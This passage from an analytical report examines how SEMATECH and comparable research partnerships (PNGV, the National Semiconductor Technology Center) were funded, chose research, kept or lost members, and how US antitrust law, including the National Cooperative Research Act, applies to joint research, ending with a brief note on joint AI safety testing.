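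Industry's contribution is even less certain. SEMATECH's members matched federal money by paying into the same budget, while companies in PNGV shared the cost of particular projects. In fiscal years 1997 to 1999, the Energy Department spent 46 percent of its PNGV money on such projects, and companies added about $130 million, roughly a third of the department's total PNGV spending. Much of the department's remaining PNGV money went to national laboratories, which cannot share costs. GAO did not obtain complete figures for the other agencies.

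The carmakers also reported spending about $980 million in 1999 on research related to PNGV's goals, or around 5 percent of their combined research budgets. That total is nearly four times what the government spent that year, but industry's contribution to shared projects at the Energy Department was only about $43 million a year. The smaller figure is incomplete, but it is the better comparison with SEMATECH's dues because much of the $980 million went to proprietary research that each company ran on its own, without coordinating with the partnership. The Energy Department's car-technology office also paid the three companies more than $39 million over the same three years.

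PNGV did not require any carmaker to commit a fixed sum to joint work. It therefore lacked the binding contributions that, in the economic models, keep members of a joint venture from relying on each other to do the research.

### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $11 billion for semiconductor research and required the Commerce Department to establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) as a consortium of government and industry. SEMATECH was an obvious model, but its members had to raise at least half of the money from the beginning, whereas the NSTC started out almost entirely on public funds.

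The department chose a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run the NSTC. Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members. Paying members would be able to use its facilities, take part in joint research and apply for funding. IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), a think tank's proposal, recommended moving slowly towards private funding, on the model of the Belgian research centre Imec. Public funds would pay for the first five years, and participation fees would become more important over the next five. The NSTC would not do much paid research for individual companies until after the first decade, when it could do so without depending on a few large customers.

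Natcast did not last long enough to try this. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce announced an award of up to $6.3 billion under a long-term agreement, bringing Natcast's total awards to about $7.4 billion. They signed the agreement on 16 January, four days before the change of administration. On 25 August the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the agreement had never been valid.

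The letter, Lutnick (2025), relies on the Government Corporation Control Act, which forbids an agency to set up a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorises it. Lutnick argued that Commerce officials had in effect created Natcast. They had picked the committee that selected its trustees and written a 250-page guide to setting it up, and Natcast had adopted the guide's draft by-laws almost word for word. Lutnick also objected that the agreement ran for ten years, required payments in advance and restricted the government's right to terminate. The department reached its conclusion after consulting the Justice Department, and it is not a court ruling.

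On 4 September Natcast (2025) told its members that it was still assessing next steps with the department, but it laid off all its staff and closed that month. Federal advance payments had supplied nearly all its money, so it could not continue without them. SEMATECH never had a ten-year guarantee, but its members paid half the costs and could continue without the government, as they later did. It was also less exposed to Lutnick's legal objection, because the chipmakers had founded it themselves and Congress named it in the law that funded it.

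GAO's *Semiconductors* (August 2026) describes what has happened since. The Commerce Department recovered most of the money it had paid Natcast, but $64.1 million had already gone on closing costs such as leases. In April 2026 the department issued a new charter under which it will run the NSTC itself. Companies that receive research awards may now have to give the government shares, royalties or some other return. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, calls this use of the centre's funds a "venture-capital approach". Three companies have received a total of $900 million on such terms, but the department has not explained how their projects fit the research programmes that Congress required.

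The charter lists private companies, the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Science Foundation as members. In May 2026, officials told GAO that they had not yet approached any of the three agencies about it. GAO estimated that the change of course had set planning back by at least two years. It recommended that the department draw up a detailed plan and timeline for the NSTC within a year, and the department agreed.

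## How the research was chosen and the results passed on

SEMATECH's members agreed on how to split the costs before they agreed on what research to fund. Their first plan, from 1987, put more than 80 percent of the budget into work inside the consortium, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer, 1990) describes plans for three production lines in Austin, for chips with features 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 microns wide. SEMATECH would operate like a leading manufacturer, except that it would sell nothing. Its engineers would develop complete processes, each a sequence of 100 or more steps that turns a blank wafer into finished chips, and members would take large blocks of these processes back to their own companies.

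The factory needed real chips to practise making, but SEMATECH did not design any. AT&T lent it the process for making SRAM and IBM lent one for DRAM, both types of memory chip. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) records that SEMATECH finished its first SRAMs in March 1989, three days early. But AT&T considered its technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the details with the other members. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that those members would therefore not benefit if SEMATECH raised the yield, the share of chips that work.

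A more advanced production line would have required members to share newer secrets. Mayer thought engineers could probably fit a whole process together only by making something close to a saleable chip, and it was uncertain whether members would supply the designs. The members also wanted different things. The largest already had advanced processes, so they had the least to gain from pooling knowledge, even though theirs was the most valuable. They mainly wanted to keep American toolmakers in business, while smaller members hoped to receive the processes themselves.

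In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore partly blames these conflicting expectations for the failure of the two lines. SEMATECH spent heavily on them and made little progress. It also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which was hard to justify because it could not sell the chips.

*Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) studied SEMATECH through observation, interviews and archives. One of its three main themes is the causes of the consortium's early disorder and ambiguity. Part of the trouble was distrust. William Spencer told a National Academies workshop about an engineer whose employer had instructed her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". Some of this caution was unnecessary. GAO reported that once members began to talk, they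 often found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

### The turn to suppliers

SEMATECH had always planned to do some *horizontal* research, among direct rivals, and some *vertical* research, with the firms that supply them. In 1989 it made vertical research its main activity.

The immediate reason was the decline of the American companies that made chipmaking equipment. An internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from US suppliers. The worst losses were in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) reports that the American share of world lithography equipment sales fell from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent in 1988. US chipmakers also said that several Japanese suppliers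 had delayed delivering advanced machines to them by two years or more. According to Mayer, someone at a conference asked Nikon's chairman whether overseas customers would get its best lithography equipment on time, and he reportedly answered, "We will provide it, when appropriate."

All the members shared this problem, and none could solve it alone. It was also easier to work on without giving away secrets, because a chipmaker might have to tell a toolmaker about its plans and chip designs but didn't have to tell the other chipmakers.

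SEMATECH quickly shifted its spending toward projects with equipment makers. According to Irwin and Klenow, these projects received less than $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. SEMATECH's purchases of equipment for its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990, though part of that drop came from finishing the factory.

Sources disagree about how far the shift went. Irwin and Klenow's figures imply that 56 percent of SEMATECH's 1991 budget went to projects with equipment makers. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) puts the share at more than 60 percent, while GAO gives 48 percent for all outside research, including work at universities. GAO's figure is close to the 47 percent SEMATECH had planned for that year, so it may reflect planned rather than actual spending.

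SEMATECH also had disputes with its suppliers over who would own the results. By the end of June 1989 it had only three contracts. It then reorganised its staff around individual projects and began to negotiate rights case by case, depending on who paid for the work and how strong the supplier's market position was. It signed fourteen more contracts in the second half of the year.

The new approach had drawbacks. Mayer noted that improving equipment already on the market was shorter-term work than SEMATECH had first planned, though the public money was partly meant to get companies to look further ahead. MCC, the computer consortium in Austin, had also moved toward shorter-term work. Its chairman, Grant Dove, said that "kings" would start large projects and "dukes and barons" would eventually capture them. The kings were chief executives willing to pay for long-term research, and the dukes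 and barons were vice-presidents with profits to worry about. Smaller members of SEMATECH also lost much of the process technology they had joined for, which later contributed to several departures.

GAO found that SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of the capacity of its chip factory, or fab, in 1992. It thought that properly studying the suppliers' problems at the start might have led to a cheaper building. Bill George, a Motorola executive who became SEMATECH's chief operating officer in 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that he had carried a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab." He found enough reasons to keep the factory open.

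Critics also disliked the way SEMATECH picked suppliers. It aimed to keep one world-class American producer in each major category of equipment, and seldom backed a second. Robert Graham, who ran the toolmaker Novellus and had no SEMATECH contracts, said this made the consortium a kingmaker that usually chose the biggest company. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor objected that some of the money returned to members through joint projects, such as one between Applied Materials and Intel. SEMATECH put the amount at 4 to 5 percent of $160 million in equipment contracts, or about $6 million to $8 million. That small share doesn't answer Graham's complaint. Supporting one firm per category made sense with a limited budget, but it put that firm's American competitors at a disadvantage.

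### Who chose the projects

Each member had a seat on SEMATECH's board of directors and another on its Executive Technical Advisory Board, which checked the progress of the research. DARPA's programme manager attended both but had no vote on the board of directors. Fourteen specialist committees below the two boards, on subjects such as lithography and yield, usually met four times a year to review technical plans.

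In 1987 American equipment and materials suppliers set up their own organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, to deal with the consortium. It had 142 member companies in January 1990, and its president held one seat on SEMATECH's board. This gave the suppliers a say in a programme that was increasingly paying for their product development, though the chipmakers had fourteen seats.

After the 1989 reorganisation, SEMATECH's staff compared American and foreign manufacturing and used the results to draw up a single list of projects. Funding went first to what SEMATECH called "show stoppers", machines for which American chipmakers might otherwise depend dangerously on foreign suppliers. "Key enablers" were next, technologies that would give members a significant advantage if they had earlier access to them. Risky projects with large possible benefits came last. A committee of SEMATECH executives approved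 each project, and the boards and member companies could comment on the list. In December 1989, after a survey of members, the managers cut back work on packaging and silicon materials.

The list also let members see whether they were getting what they had paid for. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) reports how members assessed the 57 projects active in October 1990. They judged 40 to be on schedule or no more than two months late, and 17 to be between two and five and a half months late. Ten of the 17 were among the 23 projects that the technical board had rated most important. SEMATECH then concentrated its efforts on fewer projects, cutting the number active to 37 by 1992.

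The government had less influence over the research than its half of the budget might suggest. DARPA approved each year's operating plan, but Congress had limited the Defense Department's ability to change the programme. DARPA did, however, withhold its money in 1988 until SEMATECH agreed to spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside research. The government was therefore pushing for more work with suppliers and universities a year before the members made it the priority. Almost two years after Congress created the Advisory Council to represent business leaders and senior officials, GAO found that it had not yet met because the Defense Department had not forwarded names for its seven industry seats.

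For longer-term planning, SEMATECH used the technology *roadmaps* of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body. A roadmap sets out the technical targets an industry expects to reach and roughly when. Toolmakers in particular need this because they must start developing a machine long before anyone orders it.

The move to 300-millimetre wafers shows why shared targets were useful and how they could go wrong. Moore said the whole industry had to change together because the toolmakers could not afford to develop separate generations of equipment for two wafer sizes. But some toolmakers, who had invested in 300-millimetre machines before the chipmakers were willing to use them, complained that SEMATECH had started too early. Suppliers could learn from a roadmap what their customers expected to need, but the customers had no obligation to buy it.

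### From a contract to a member's factory

The wafer stepper, one of the most important machines in a chip factory, projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer one part at a time. GCA, an American company once strong in steppers, had lost much of its market to Nikon. Mayer says GCA's relations with its American customers had almost ended.

SEMATECH planned to buy 15 to 20 of GCA's existing steppers, at about $1.6 million each, and place them with at least five member companies. The members would run the steppers on their own production lines with GCA's technical support, compare them with foreign machines, improve them and share what they learned. GCA would get revenue, detailed reports from working factories that could help it design its next model, and another chance with customers who had stopped considering its products.

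By early 1991 the plan had put an improved GCA stepper into a few members' factories, but it had not yet made GCA competitive again. Member executives interviewed by GAO named the stepper among the SEMATECH technologies their companies had adopted. The more advanced model, the XLS, was late and still had lens problems. Three of the seven executives feared that GCA would miss the period when chipmakers were choosing equipment for their next factories. Three others said that SEMATECH had taken GCA from no chance of competing in the world market to some chance.

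Much of the testing for other machines took place in Austin. Most suppliers could not afford a *clean room*, the nearly dust-free space that chipmaking requires, so SEMATECH let them install equipment in part of its own. Its engineers might send tens of thousands of wafers through the same few steps until a machine broke down, then find the cause, fix it and start again. These tests did not require a complete production line, and SEMATECH could share the results without revealing how AT&T or IBM made its chips.

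Four of the seven executives said their companies had adopted SEMATECH's methods for evaluating and improving equipment. Members had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity, so methods they agreed on could become standard across the industry. Toolmakers could then spend less on adapting their machines to each customer. One member told GAO that the companies would not have adopted common standards on their own.

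SEMATECH also tried to change how chipmakers treated their suppliers. In June 1990 its members approved guidelines for sharing their plans with key American suppliers, giving them more data on how their machines performed, and supporting their product development. Executives from 23 of 26 suppliers later told GAO that relations had improved. Their accounts are better evidence than the guidelines alone, because the suppliers were the ones with reason to complain.

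Some horizontal research also produced results that members could use. In November 1988 SEMATECH gave them the blueprints and specifications for its Austin factory, and more than 200 people from the member companies and the Defense Department attended a three-day workshop on how to build one. They asked 194 questions, many about costs, equipment and safety, which SEMATECH later answered in writing. Six members planned to copy the technology in new or existing factories. The chipmakers could evidently share manufacturing knowledge directly when it came from joint work and didn't reveal any company's own process.

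### Engineers on loan

Engineers on loan from member firms, known as *assignees*, carried much of this knowledge back to their firms. Irwin and Klenow count about 220 assignees among SEMATECH's 400 technical staff, each staying 6 to 30 months. Members that contributed more money could generally send more assignees. SEMATECH reimbursed the assignees' salaries, so they probably do not explain why Intel estimated its yearly investment at more than the maximum dues.

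Five of the seven executives GAO interviewed in 1991 thought personal contact was the most effective way to pass on results. An engineer who has spent two years with a machine will know not only the settings given in a report but also what happened when other settings failed. Assignees also got to know engineers at other companies, and one executive thought this broader perspective would help members make better decisions.

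Companies were tempted to keep their best engineers for themselves. SEMATECH looked for people in the top 10 to 15 percent of their field, with five to ten years of relevant experience. To reassure the companies that lent them, it promised not to hire an assignee permanently without the employer's consent. Spencer thought the engineers also needed to see a career benefit, such as a promotion when they returned.

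The evidence on the assignees' quality is mixed. The Los Angeles Times reported that members had refused to commit their best engineers. The executives GAO interviewed rated the assignees highly, but they were partly judging people their own companies had chosen. SEMATECH's hiring records are more informative. GAO took a random sample of 20 assignees and found interview evaluations for 16. Ten of the 16 had at least one "outstanding" rating, and the other six had nothing better than "acceptable". Five of those six had arrived in late 1988 or January 1989, when SEMATECH was expanding fast, so quality may well have improved once the expansion slowed.

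The engineers were mostly satisfied. GAO interviewed 19 assignees who had returned to their companies, and 14 called their time at SEMATECH valuable or very valuable. Thirteen said the same about its effect on their careers, and almost all said they would have gone again.

### Who else could use the results

SEMATECH at first tried to reserve its results for its members temporarily. Its by-laws barred toolmakers from selling non-members any equipment developed with its help for one year. It also licensed its technical knowledge only to members for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty.

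These rules suited a consortium whose members were paying for an advantage over other chipmakers. They made less sense once the main aim became rescuing the toolmakers, who needed as many customers as possible. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, and a supplier that had to wait a year before selling there could lose the market to Nikon or another rival. Toolmakers and non-members criticized the delay.

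In late 1991 SEMATECH suspended its restriction on suppliers' sales to non-members. GAO notes that a supplier could then sell a product anywhere as soon as it was ready for market, even to the members' Japanese competitors. Members still had a valuable lead because they kept a right of first acceptance, which Irwin and Klenow say let them obtain new equipment six to nine months before non-members. SEMATECH also abolished its two-year exclusive licences.

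The change gave companies less reason to join. The president of VLSI Research, which monitored the industry, warned that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem unless members received some specific competitive benefit. However, free riding does not seem to have been the main reason companies stayed out. GAO interviewed executives at ten American chipmakers that had not joined, and most gave the dues as their main reason. They generally said they had benefited only slightly, if at all, from the research. The interviews took place between mid-1991 and mid-1992, when the new rules had had little time to take effect, so outsiders may have gained more later. Four of the ten said SEMATECH could help them most by providing information about its programme or access to its workshops and technical papers, and GAO suggested a form of associate membership that might provide this.

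### Shared components and separate cars

The vehicle partnership, PNGV, planned to share research on components and leave each carmaker to build its own car. Sloane (1999), in *Factors Contributing to the Success of the Partnership for a New Generation*, describes the arrangement from inside General Motors. The government and the companies started with the performance they wanted from the whole car, used computer models to test combinations of technologies, and set targets for each part. The government supported the riskiest research, and the carmakers were responsible for delivering the vehicles.

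Joint technical teams from carmakers, suppliers, government agencies, national laboratories and universities worked on the components. The National Research Council's *Outstanding Program Issues* (1997) credits them with tackling many problems that a single carmaker or supplier probably would not have attempted. The reviewers also thought the teams made existing government research more productive by putting scientists who had been working separately in contact with the people who would use their results.

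PNGV planned to choose the most promising technologies at the end of 1997 and then concentrate on them. SEMATECH could revise its list of projects each year, but the carmakers needed to fix the main features of their cars in time to build them by 2000. The reviewers doubted that one round of selection could eliminate everything except the winners. The technologies that would be ready in time were likely to fall well short of the fuel and cost targets without substantial advances, while fuel cells, gas turbines and other unconventional options would probably need longer than the programme allowed. The reviewers recommended continuing the longer-term research anyway. PNGV selected lightweight materials, direct-injection engines, hybrid electric drives and fuel cells, so it kept at least one option, fuel cells, that was unlikely to be ready in time.

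Each company then designed its own concept car. Sloane expected three different approaches to saving weight, at least two of them using aluminium structures. The carmakers could therefore learn about materials and engines together and still compete on the finished vehicle. SEMATECH settled on a similar boundary between the machines its members used and the chips they made, but only after spending heavily on production lines that required members' own processes.

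PNGV had a weaker way of getting its results into use. SEMATECH's members needed new equipment for their factories and could buy the improved machines from suppliers. A carmaker had to decide that a fuel-saving component was worth putting into a car, and American buyers gave it little reason to. In the surveys Sloane cites, fuel economy was buyers' second priority in 1980 and their fifteenth in 1994. The low demand probably made the research easier to share, since no company expected to win many customers with it, but it also left companies in no hurry to sell the results.

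## Why some members left and what kept the others

SEMATECH faced outright departures, but it also faced members that paid their dues while sending weak engineers and keeping their best knowledge to themselves, and firms that never joined but used whatever results leaked out. Its rules were mostly about money, so they were better at preventing a sudden exit than at making members share what they knew.

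### The departures of the early 1990s

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they would withdraw, and Harris followed in January 1993. That left eleven members, or ten without NCR, which AT&T had bought. In February 1994 the press reported that AT&T had told SEMATECH it might leave in two years.

According to Irwin and Klenow, LSI, Micron and Harris all complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. The timing of the first two resignations is consistent with this complaint. They came three months after the Los Angeles Times reported, in October 1991, that the shift towards equipment makers had accelerated under William Spencer.

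The dates of the actual exits are less clear. Members had to give two years' notice, so LSI and Micron should have stayed until early 1994, yet GAO listed both as having withdrawn by September 1992. Two months earlier, GAO had described Micron as only planning to withdraw. Most sources probably date a departure from its announcement, though SEMATECH may have let the two firms leave early. Micron had lost interest by then and was the only member that did not answer GAO's survey that year.

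AT&T did not leave. Its chip business, by then a separate company called Lucent, was still a member in the late 1990s.

A member that complains about the direction of research may really think the research isn't worth the dues. In a study that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan looked at how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose considerably for members that made both chips and the systems that used them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but only a little for members that mainly made chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. LSI and Micron also mainly made chips, so investors may not have expected much from their membership either. This explains the departures only partly, because Intel stayed until 2015, while AT&T, one of the firms whose shares gained, gave notice.

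Size probably mattered too, because the same improvement saves a large manufacturer far more than a small one. Intel believed that better yields and more efficient production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, many times its annual investment in the consortium.

Micron's later return also suggests that it had found the full programme poor value. It came back in 2007, but only to SEMATECH's manufacturing programme, whose goals a spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) were "better aligned for our business needs". The projects that interested Micron included equipment improvement, even though its stated reason for leaving was that SEMATECH spent too much on equipment makers. Its needs may have changed in fifteen years. Still, the stated complaint fits well with the low value of the research, because the turn to suppliers left smaller members paying full dues for research that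 suited larger firms better.

### Members who held back

SEMATECH could require members to pay dues but not to send their best people. According to CSIS, many companies did so anyway, partly because Robert Noyce and then Spencer cajoled them and partly because they wanted the full benefit of their dues. The second reason was probably more durable, since a company that sent a weak engineer was likely to get less back.

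Even when member companies sent good engineers, some pushed pet projects from their own companies that had little to do with SEMATECH's strategy. SEMATECH responded with an investment council, which set openly understood spending rules and reduced the competition among managers for control of contracts.

Getting members to reveal what they knew about their own factories was harder. One partial solution was *blind benchmarking*, in which members anonymously contributed about 50 measures of their performance. Each company could recognise its own figures but not those of any other. One found that it was paying more for electricity than everyone else and used the data to negotiate a lower rate. Others discovered that they were behind their competitors. The figures showed a company where it was weak, but it still needed somebody to explain how the best factory got its results.

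### Firms that never joined

Five of the ten non-members that GAO interviewed thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's competitive position to at least a moderate extent, though most had stayed out because of the dues. Approving of the consortium without paying for it is consistent with free riding, but also with having little use for the research. Xilinx, one of the ten, designed chips but paid other companies to make them. GAO was unsure whether lower minimum dues would persuade more small manufacturers to join.

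Horrigan found some evidence that non-members' shares also gained from SEMATECH's announcements, so free riding was at least possible.

Cypress Semiconductor had a different grievance. Its president, T. J. Rodgers, argued publicly that SEMATECH was using taxpayers' money to put Cypress at a disadvantage. Brink Lindsey, a trade lawyer with foreign clients, told the story in a hostile article in Reason. In 1989 Cypress engineers visited Westech, a maker of wafer-polishing machines, and noticed a machine in a back room that they were not allowed to inspect. Rodgers telephoned Westech's president and got evasive answers.

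A year later Rodgers was an expert witness in a lawsuit over whether the consortium owed local taxes, and gained access to SEMATECH's contract with Westech. The contract barred Westech from selling the machine to non-members for a year after its normal introduction. SEMATECH acknowledged such agreements and defended them, arguing that its members had paid for the technology and should have the first chance to buy it.

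Rodgers took the matter to Congress in July 1991, and SEMATECH suspended the restriction later that year. His objection has some merit, because Cypress was offering to buy a machine, not asking for free research, and half of SEMATECH's funding was public.

Rodgers also described the joint projects that returned money to members as "kickback" schemes. Intel tested one etching machine in its own factory and in return received the machine, worth $1.5 million, plus $700,000 for installation and $1.2 million for the evaluation. The total was about 23 percent of Intel's yearly dues.

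These projects gave the chosen members a private benefit that they would lose by leaving. "Kickback" seems too strong a word for it, because the members did real work in return and toolmakers needed tests on working production lines.

### What kept the others in

The two-year notice rule is the best-supported explanation for why members stayed. If departing members owed dues throughout the notice period, one paying the old maximum of $15 million a year would have owed another $30 million after deciding to leave. The rule did not prevent departures, but it gave the consortium time to bargain.

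Soon after foreign companies joined SEMATECH in 1998, Motorola gave notice that it would withdraw in two years unless the consortium's research moved closer to Motorola's interests. Tech Monitor reported that SEMATECH was expected to hold talks to keep Motorola. Lucent and Conexant, formerly Rockwell's chip business, reportedly also had doubts, but SEMATECH had persuaded them to stay. But National Semiconductor had left the year before, and Compaq, which had inherited Digital Equipment's membership, was expected to follow.

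Large firms have more leverage when they threaten to leave. Motorola paid about a seventh of the budget, so SEMATECH could hardly ignore it. In 1992 SEMATECH officials had suggested to GAO that federal funding might continue until one of the largest members withdrew because it was no longer benefiting enough. This would have been a sensible test of whether the consortium was useful to big chipmakers, but it would also have let each of them threaten to end all federal funding by leaving, which no small member could have done.

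The minimum dues ruled out token payments but did nothing about the quality of a member's engineers.

The evidence that early access to equipment kept members in is weaker. SEMATECH suspended the one-year restriction in late 1991, and LSI and Micron resigned within weeks or months, but they complained about the research programme. Eleven members stayed even though their head start had shrunk. If exclusivity had been the main attraction, more of them should have left.

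Matching funds do not seem to have been essential either, though they should have been a strong reason to stay, since a firm that left gave up the use of research half funded by the government. When the subsidy ended in 1996, the members kept SEMATECH going and, as Flamm and Wang point out, contributed more than they had before. But National Semiconductor left and Motorola gave notice within a few years of the change. CSIS considers the loss of federal money a long-term weakness, because the consortium shrank and the foreign members only partly made up the difference. So the remaining firms valued the research enough to pay for it themselves, but probably could not afford as much of it.

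The effect of Noyce's reputation is the hardest to judge. No member announced its departure before he died in June 1990, and the first resignations came about nineteen months later. But the money for equipment makers, which the departing members complained about, was growing over the same period. There is better evidence that Noyce helped with staffing, where CSIS directly credits his persuasion, than that he kept firms from leaving.

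### Letting members choose

SEMATECH's members paid into a single budget. At MCC, the computer consortium in Austin, each member chose which research programmes to fund and received the results of those it funded, so a company that wanted better software tools did not have to pay for work on chip packaging.

Letting firms choose which programmes to fund avoids the complaint that LSI, Micron and Harris made about SEMATECH, since no firm has to pay for a programme that has drifted from its interests. But it makes shared work harder to fund. Suppose ten firms would each get $1 million of benefit from a shared testing method that costs $5 million. With a single budget, each firm pays $500,000 and gains $500,000 overall. If the method is a separate programme and firms that don't pay will still get some of the results, each firm has reason to let the other nine fund it. Programmes that a few sponsors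 want badly are therefore the most likely to survive.

MCC's drift towards shorter-term work is consistent with this, although SEMATECH's research also became shorter-term under a common budget. Firms also left MCC despite having the freedom to choose. Some of the turnover came from mergers and takeovers in the computer industry, so it is weak evidence against the arrangement, but MCC clearly had not found a way to keep its members.

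SEMATECH later moved in MCC's direction. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2011) describes a "council membership" that was also available in SEMATECH's manufacturing programme, which Micron had joined in 2007. Councils let managers compare their operations, share good practice and hear from experts. This resembled the associate membership that GAO had suggested for small firms in 1992. The same notice lists 18 organisations added to the venture, including LSI and, two decades after Rodgers's testimony, Cypress, but does not specify which kind of membership they took.

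### Albany and the break-up

SEMATECH moved its headquarters to Albany in 2007, and much of its research followed. *Sematech Moves Two Chip Programs to Albany, New York* (Area Development, 2010) reports that the consortium decided that year to move its manufacturing programme there, which was its largest, along with another on the early steps of making a chip.

An anonymous former member blamed the break-up on New York's growing role. This person told Semiconductor Engineering that SEMATECH had gone from being funded by its members to a mix of public and private funding under the state, that long-standing members lost authority as a result, and that collaboration then stalled. SEMATECH declined to comment. The account is plausible, but Intel, Samsung and TSMC all stayed in a separate Albany consortium on 450-millimetre wafers, which the same New York university system oversaw.

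Intel's departure is the best documented. In a statement quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Week In Review*, the company said it had given notice two years earlier, which puts its decision in about 2013. It believed it could achieve its goals "through other organizations and methods". Intel already belonged to Imec, the Belgian research centre, as did Samsung and TSMC. The reports that Samsung and TSMC then left SEMATECH rest mostly on unnamed industry sources, and neither company's reasons are known.

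Four successive Department of Justice notices, covering filings from January to September 2015, list 34 withdrawals from SEMATECH and only 10 additions. Many of those leaving were suppliers, but the notice of the June filing also lists the chipmakers UMC, Renesas and ON Semiconductor, as well as Qualcomm and LSI. Not every withdrawal was a judgment on SEMATECH, since Freescale and Winbond withdrew in January and were back by June. Texas Instruments was added in March. None of the four notices mentions Intel, Samsung or TSMC, so they are not a complete record of who left in those months.

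Robert Maire, a consultant, suggested in SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* that Intel left because the industry had consolidated. Pooling research made sense, he argued, when there were 50 to 100 chip companies and none could afford the longer-term projects alone. By 2015 three or four giants dominated, and each could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project. Maire was guessing at Intel's motives, and his argument doesn't explain why the giants still paid to belong to Imec. They were apparently willing to pool some research, but wanted fewer partners and had a better-funded alternative. CSIS notes that public money still covered a quarter of Imec's budget after 40 years.

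When the State University of New York Polytechnic Institute took over SEMATECH in May 2015, it changed what companies paid for. Risto Puhakka of VLSI Research told Semiconductor Engineering that companies would sign up for individual projects and get those projects' results, instead of buying membership in the whole consortium. Projects without sponsors would end.

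## Antitrust law and joint research

Because of antitrust law, government notices recorded which firms joined and left SEMATECH. Competitors that work together risk an antitrust lawsuit, but a research consortium that discloses its members to the government owes less in damages if it loses.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main tests that courts use to apply it. Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, condemning them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually belong to this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the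 harm.

Suppose competing winegrowers all have mildew in their vineyards. If they hire a plant scientist together, a court would apply the rule of reason and probably approve, since they still compete on the wine. If they agree on a price per bottle, it would condemn the agreement per se. An agreement to leave a third of every vineyard unplanted, because mildew spreads faster among crowded vines, is harder to classify. It might well save grapes, but it also restricts output, and a court applying the per se test would not consider whether it reduced mildew.

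The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, and those who win normally recover *treble damages*, or three times what they lost. Companies that cooperate therefore risk being sued even if the government supports their work.

### The 1984 Act and its extensions

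Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act three years before chipmakers founded SEMATECH. The Act originally covered only joint research and development. In 1993 Congress extended it to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and in 2004 Congress extended it to organisations that write technical standards. Congress's 1993 findings, reproduced in the U.S. Code, suggest that companies may have been wrong to think antitrust law hindered useful cooperation, so the Act was partly meant to reassure them.

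The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 defines a joint venture broadly. Under it, two or more companies can do experiments, develop basic engineering techniques, build and test prototypes, or exchange research information, and they can run their own facilities and license the results. SEMATECH's factory in Austin fits this description easily.

According to the Department of Justice's guide *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, a venture gets some of the benefits automatically. Courts must judge it by the rule of reason under both federal and state antitrust laws. A venture that wins a case can also recover its legal costs, though the U.S. Code limits this to claims that were frivolous, unreasonable, baseless or in bad faith.

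To gain protection from treble damages, a joint research venture must notify the Justice Department and the FTC. Within 90 days of the members signing a written agreement, one of them must write to both agencies, naming all the members and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The Justice Department then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The protection starts when the notice appears, or after the 30 days if the department is late. To keep it, the venture must report every change of membership within 90 days.

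Suppose a court later finds that the venture illegally cost another company $20 million. If the members had filed a notification, they would owe that amount plus interest from the date of the injury and the other side's legal costs, instead of $60 million.

Notification does not amount to approval. A Department of Justice manual instructs staff to check each filing for antitrust problems and to prepare the public notice whether or not the check leads to an inquiry. A notified venture can still lose an antitrust case under the rule of reason, in which case the Act only reduces the damages.

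The Act does not cover agreements to divide up a market or to restrict what members make or sell outside the venture. It covers exchanges of information about prices, costs or members' own production only if the venture reasonably needs them. It covers restrictions on members' participation in other research only where these are reasonably necessary to stop someone misappropriating confidential information or results. Conduct the Act does not cover is not necessarily illegal, but the ordinary antitrust tests apply to it, including the per se test. SEMATECH's by-laws kept it well away from most of these activities.

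### Safety research under the Act

Felstead reviews the kinds of safety work that AI developers might do together and thinks most are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns.

In joint testing, developers check one another's models for dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or design the tests together. The Act covers this kind of experimental research. The antitrust risk is greater if the models are unreleased, because the testers may work out what a competitor plans to sell and when.

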